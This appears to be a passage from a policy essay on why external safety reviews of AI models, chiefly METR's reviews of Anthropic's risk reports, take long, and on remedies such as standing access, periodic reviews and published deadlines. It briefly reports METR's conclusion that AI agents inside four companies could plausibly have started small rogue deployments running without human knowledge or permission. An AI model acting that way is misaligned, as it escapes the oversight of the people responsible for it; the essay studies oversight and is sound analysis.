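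METR called this assessment preliminary. It covered one kind of ability and didn't judge whether Anthropic's overall case for the model's safety held up. Because it appeared in the model's system card, a reader could easily mistake it for the completed third-party review.

### Redaction and weak incentives

Redaction seems to have caused little delay in METR's reviews of Anthropic. Anthropic's check before publication took eight days in March and at most 11 in May. In the autumn, METR published its study of Anthropic's research speed a week after finishing its work there. These figures may not include the time spent on every dispute over redactions, because the two sides could also negotiate during the work.

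The disputes may have been short partly because METR avoided conflict. In its report on the four companies, METR said that its need for strong working relationships with them affected its judgement about which redactions to challenge. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. A more combative reviewer might publish more of the evidence but take longer to do so.

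Amodei has said Anthropic could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Someone with legal power could settle the question in particular cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full version of METR's study, though the public might still not see it.

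A company also has little reason to hurry when nothing depends on the result. Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6 when it asked METR to review the sabotage report, so a delay did not reduce its sales. The Hugging Face investigation went much faster. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR spent six days on site at OpenAI and published its findings on 26 August, within two months of the July break-in. Investigating one incident is a narrower job than reviewing a whole risk report, but OpenAI also had an urgent public problem and a strong reason to cooperate.

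### Remedies and their costs

Standing access would remove much of the delay at the start. An evaluator who already has a contract and a company laptop, and who knows the systems, can begin work on a new model as soon as it exists. But a permanent account is also a permanent target for thieves, and Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting how long access lasts. The evaluator may also become too friendly with the staff. Edwards calls embedding auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo shares this concern, although he also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, and access to people is easier to get on site. Companies could rotate evaluators every year or so, but each new one would have to learn how the company works.

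Another option is to review the company at regular intervals instead of each model. METR's spring exercise worked this way. It didn't depend on a release date, and it covered models that the public couldn't use. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

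METR's findings still aged quickly. METR published them on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed. It expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining a rogue deployment within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Anthropic released several models in the meantime, so periodic reviews would need to be supplemented with a shorter check whenever a company releases or starts using a much more capable model.

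The strongest remedy would be to make release conditional on a finished review. The company would then have a reason to settle the contract and hand over the evidence early. But if Anthropic had had to wait 73 or 83 days for METR each time, each model would have spent much of its useful life unreleased. The EU's shortage of notified bodies could delay medical devices in the same way. The handful of qualified reviewers would also come under great pressure to approve models quickly.

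A reviewer would also have less evidence before release. Without the record of public use that it relied on for Opus 4.6, METR might have needed much better tests or had to say it couldn't reach a conclusion. And unless the condition also covered internal use, a company could keep using an unreviewed model to write code and train its successor.

A staged release is a compromise that can give reviewers time to study a model in practice before its developer sells it more widely. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Limited access doesn't guarantee containment, however, and *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026) describes reports that an unauthorised group may have got into the model anyway.

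Setting deadlines and publishing the reasons for delays would be a much easier option. When a company publishes a risk report, it could name the reviewer, say whether the reviewer has access yet, and give a date for the review. If it missed the date, it would have to explain why. METR already publishes a history of each stage after a review is finished, so publishing this information earlier shouldn't be difficult. It would also stop companies from withdrawing from a review without saying so.

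A deadline might make a reviewer less thorough, and a company could use up the time by answering questions slowly. The reviewer should therefore be free to publish its own account of any delay. Some details, such as the name of an unreleased model, would have to stay secret, but "waiting for access" reveals very little. Companies could start doing this with their next reports.

Pooled funding would help cover the cost of reviews. Three audits a year for each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $18 million at $1 million per audit, the low end of the estimate for AAL-2. That is a small sum for companies of their size. A fund could also pay for security staff and secure rooms that small evaluators can't afford. But somebody would have to run the fund and decide who was qualified, and it could take years to train enough reviewers to spend the money well.

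### What to infer from a pending review

A pending review is not evidence that a model is safe. Even if a company names a very good reviewer, outsiders don't know whether the reviewer agrees with the company until the reviewer reports its findings.

A pending review is evidence of trouble only if the review would normally have been finished by then. Suppose one model in ten has a serious problem. A month after the risk report, nearly all reviews are unfinished, whether or not the model has a problem, so a pending review leaves the chance of a serious problem at about 10%. Now suppose that after six months 5% of reviews of sound models are still unfinished, compared with 30% of reviews of models with a serious problem, because companies are more likely to dispute serious findings or withdraw. A review still pending at that point raises the chance of a serious problem to 40%.

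These percentages are invented, and there are too few reviews to estimate the real ones. METR's four reviews of reports already completed or released took between 29 and 83 days. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in at least three of them, so they are little evidence of how long an unfavourable review would take.

Judging by that limited record, a review of a similar report that is still pending after three months is late enough to deserve an explanation. If the reviewer confirms that it started late or had to deal with a security incident, readers can infer little about the model from the delay. They have more reason to worry if the company won't say whether the reviewer has access or whether the review is still going ahead.
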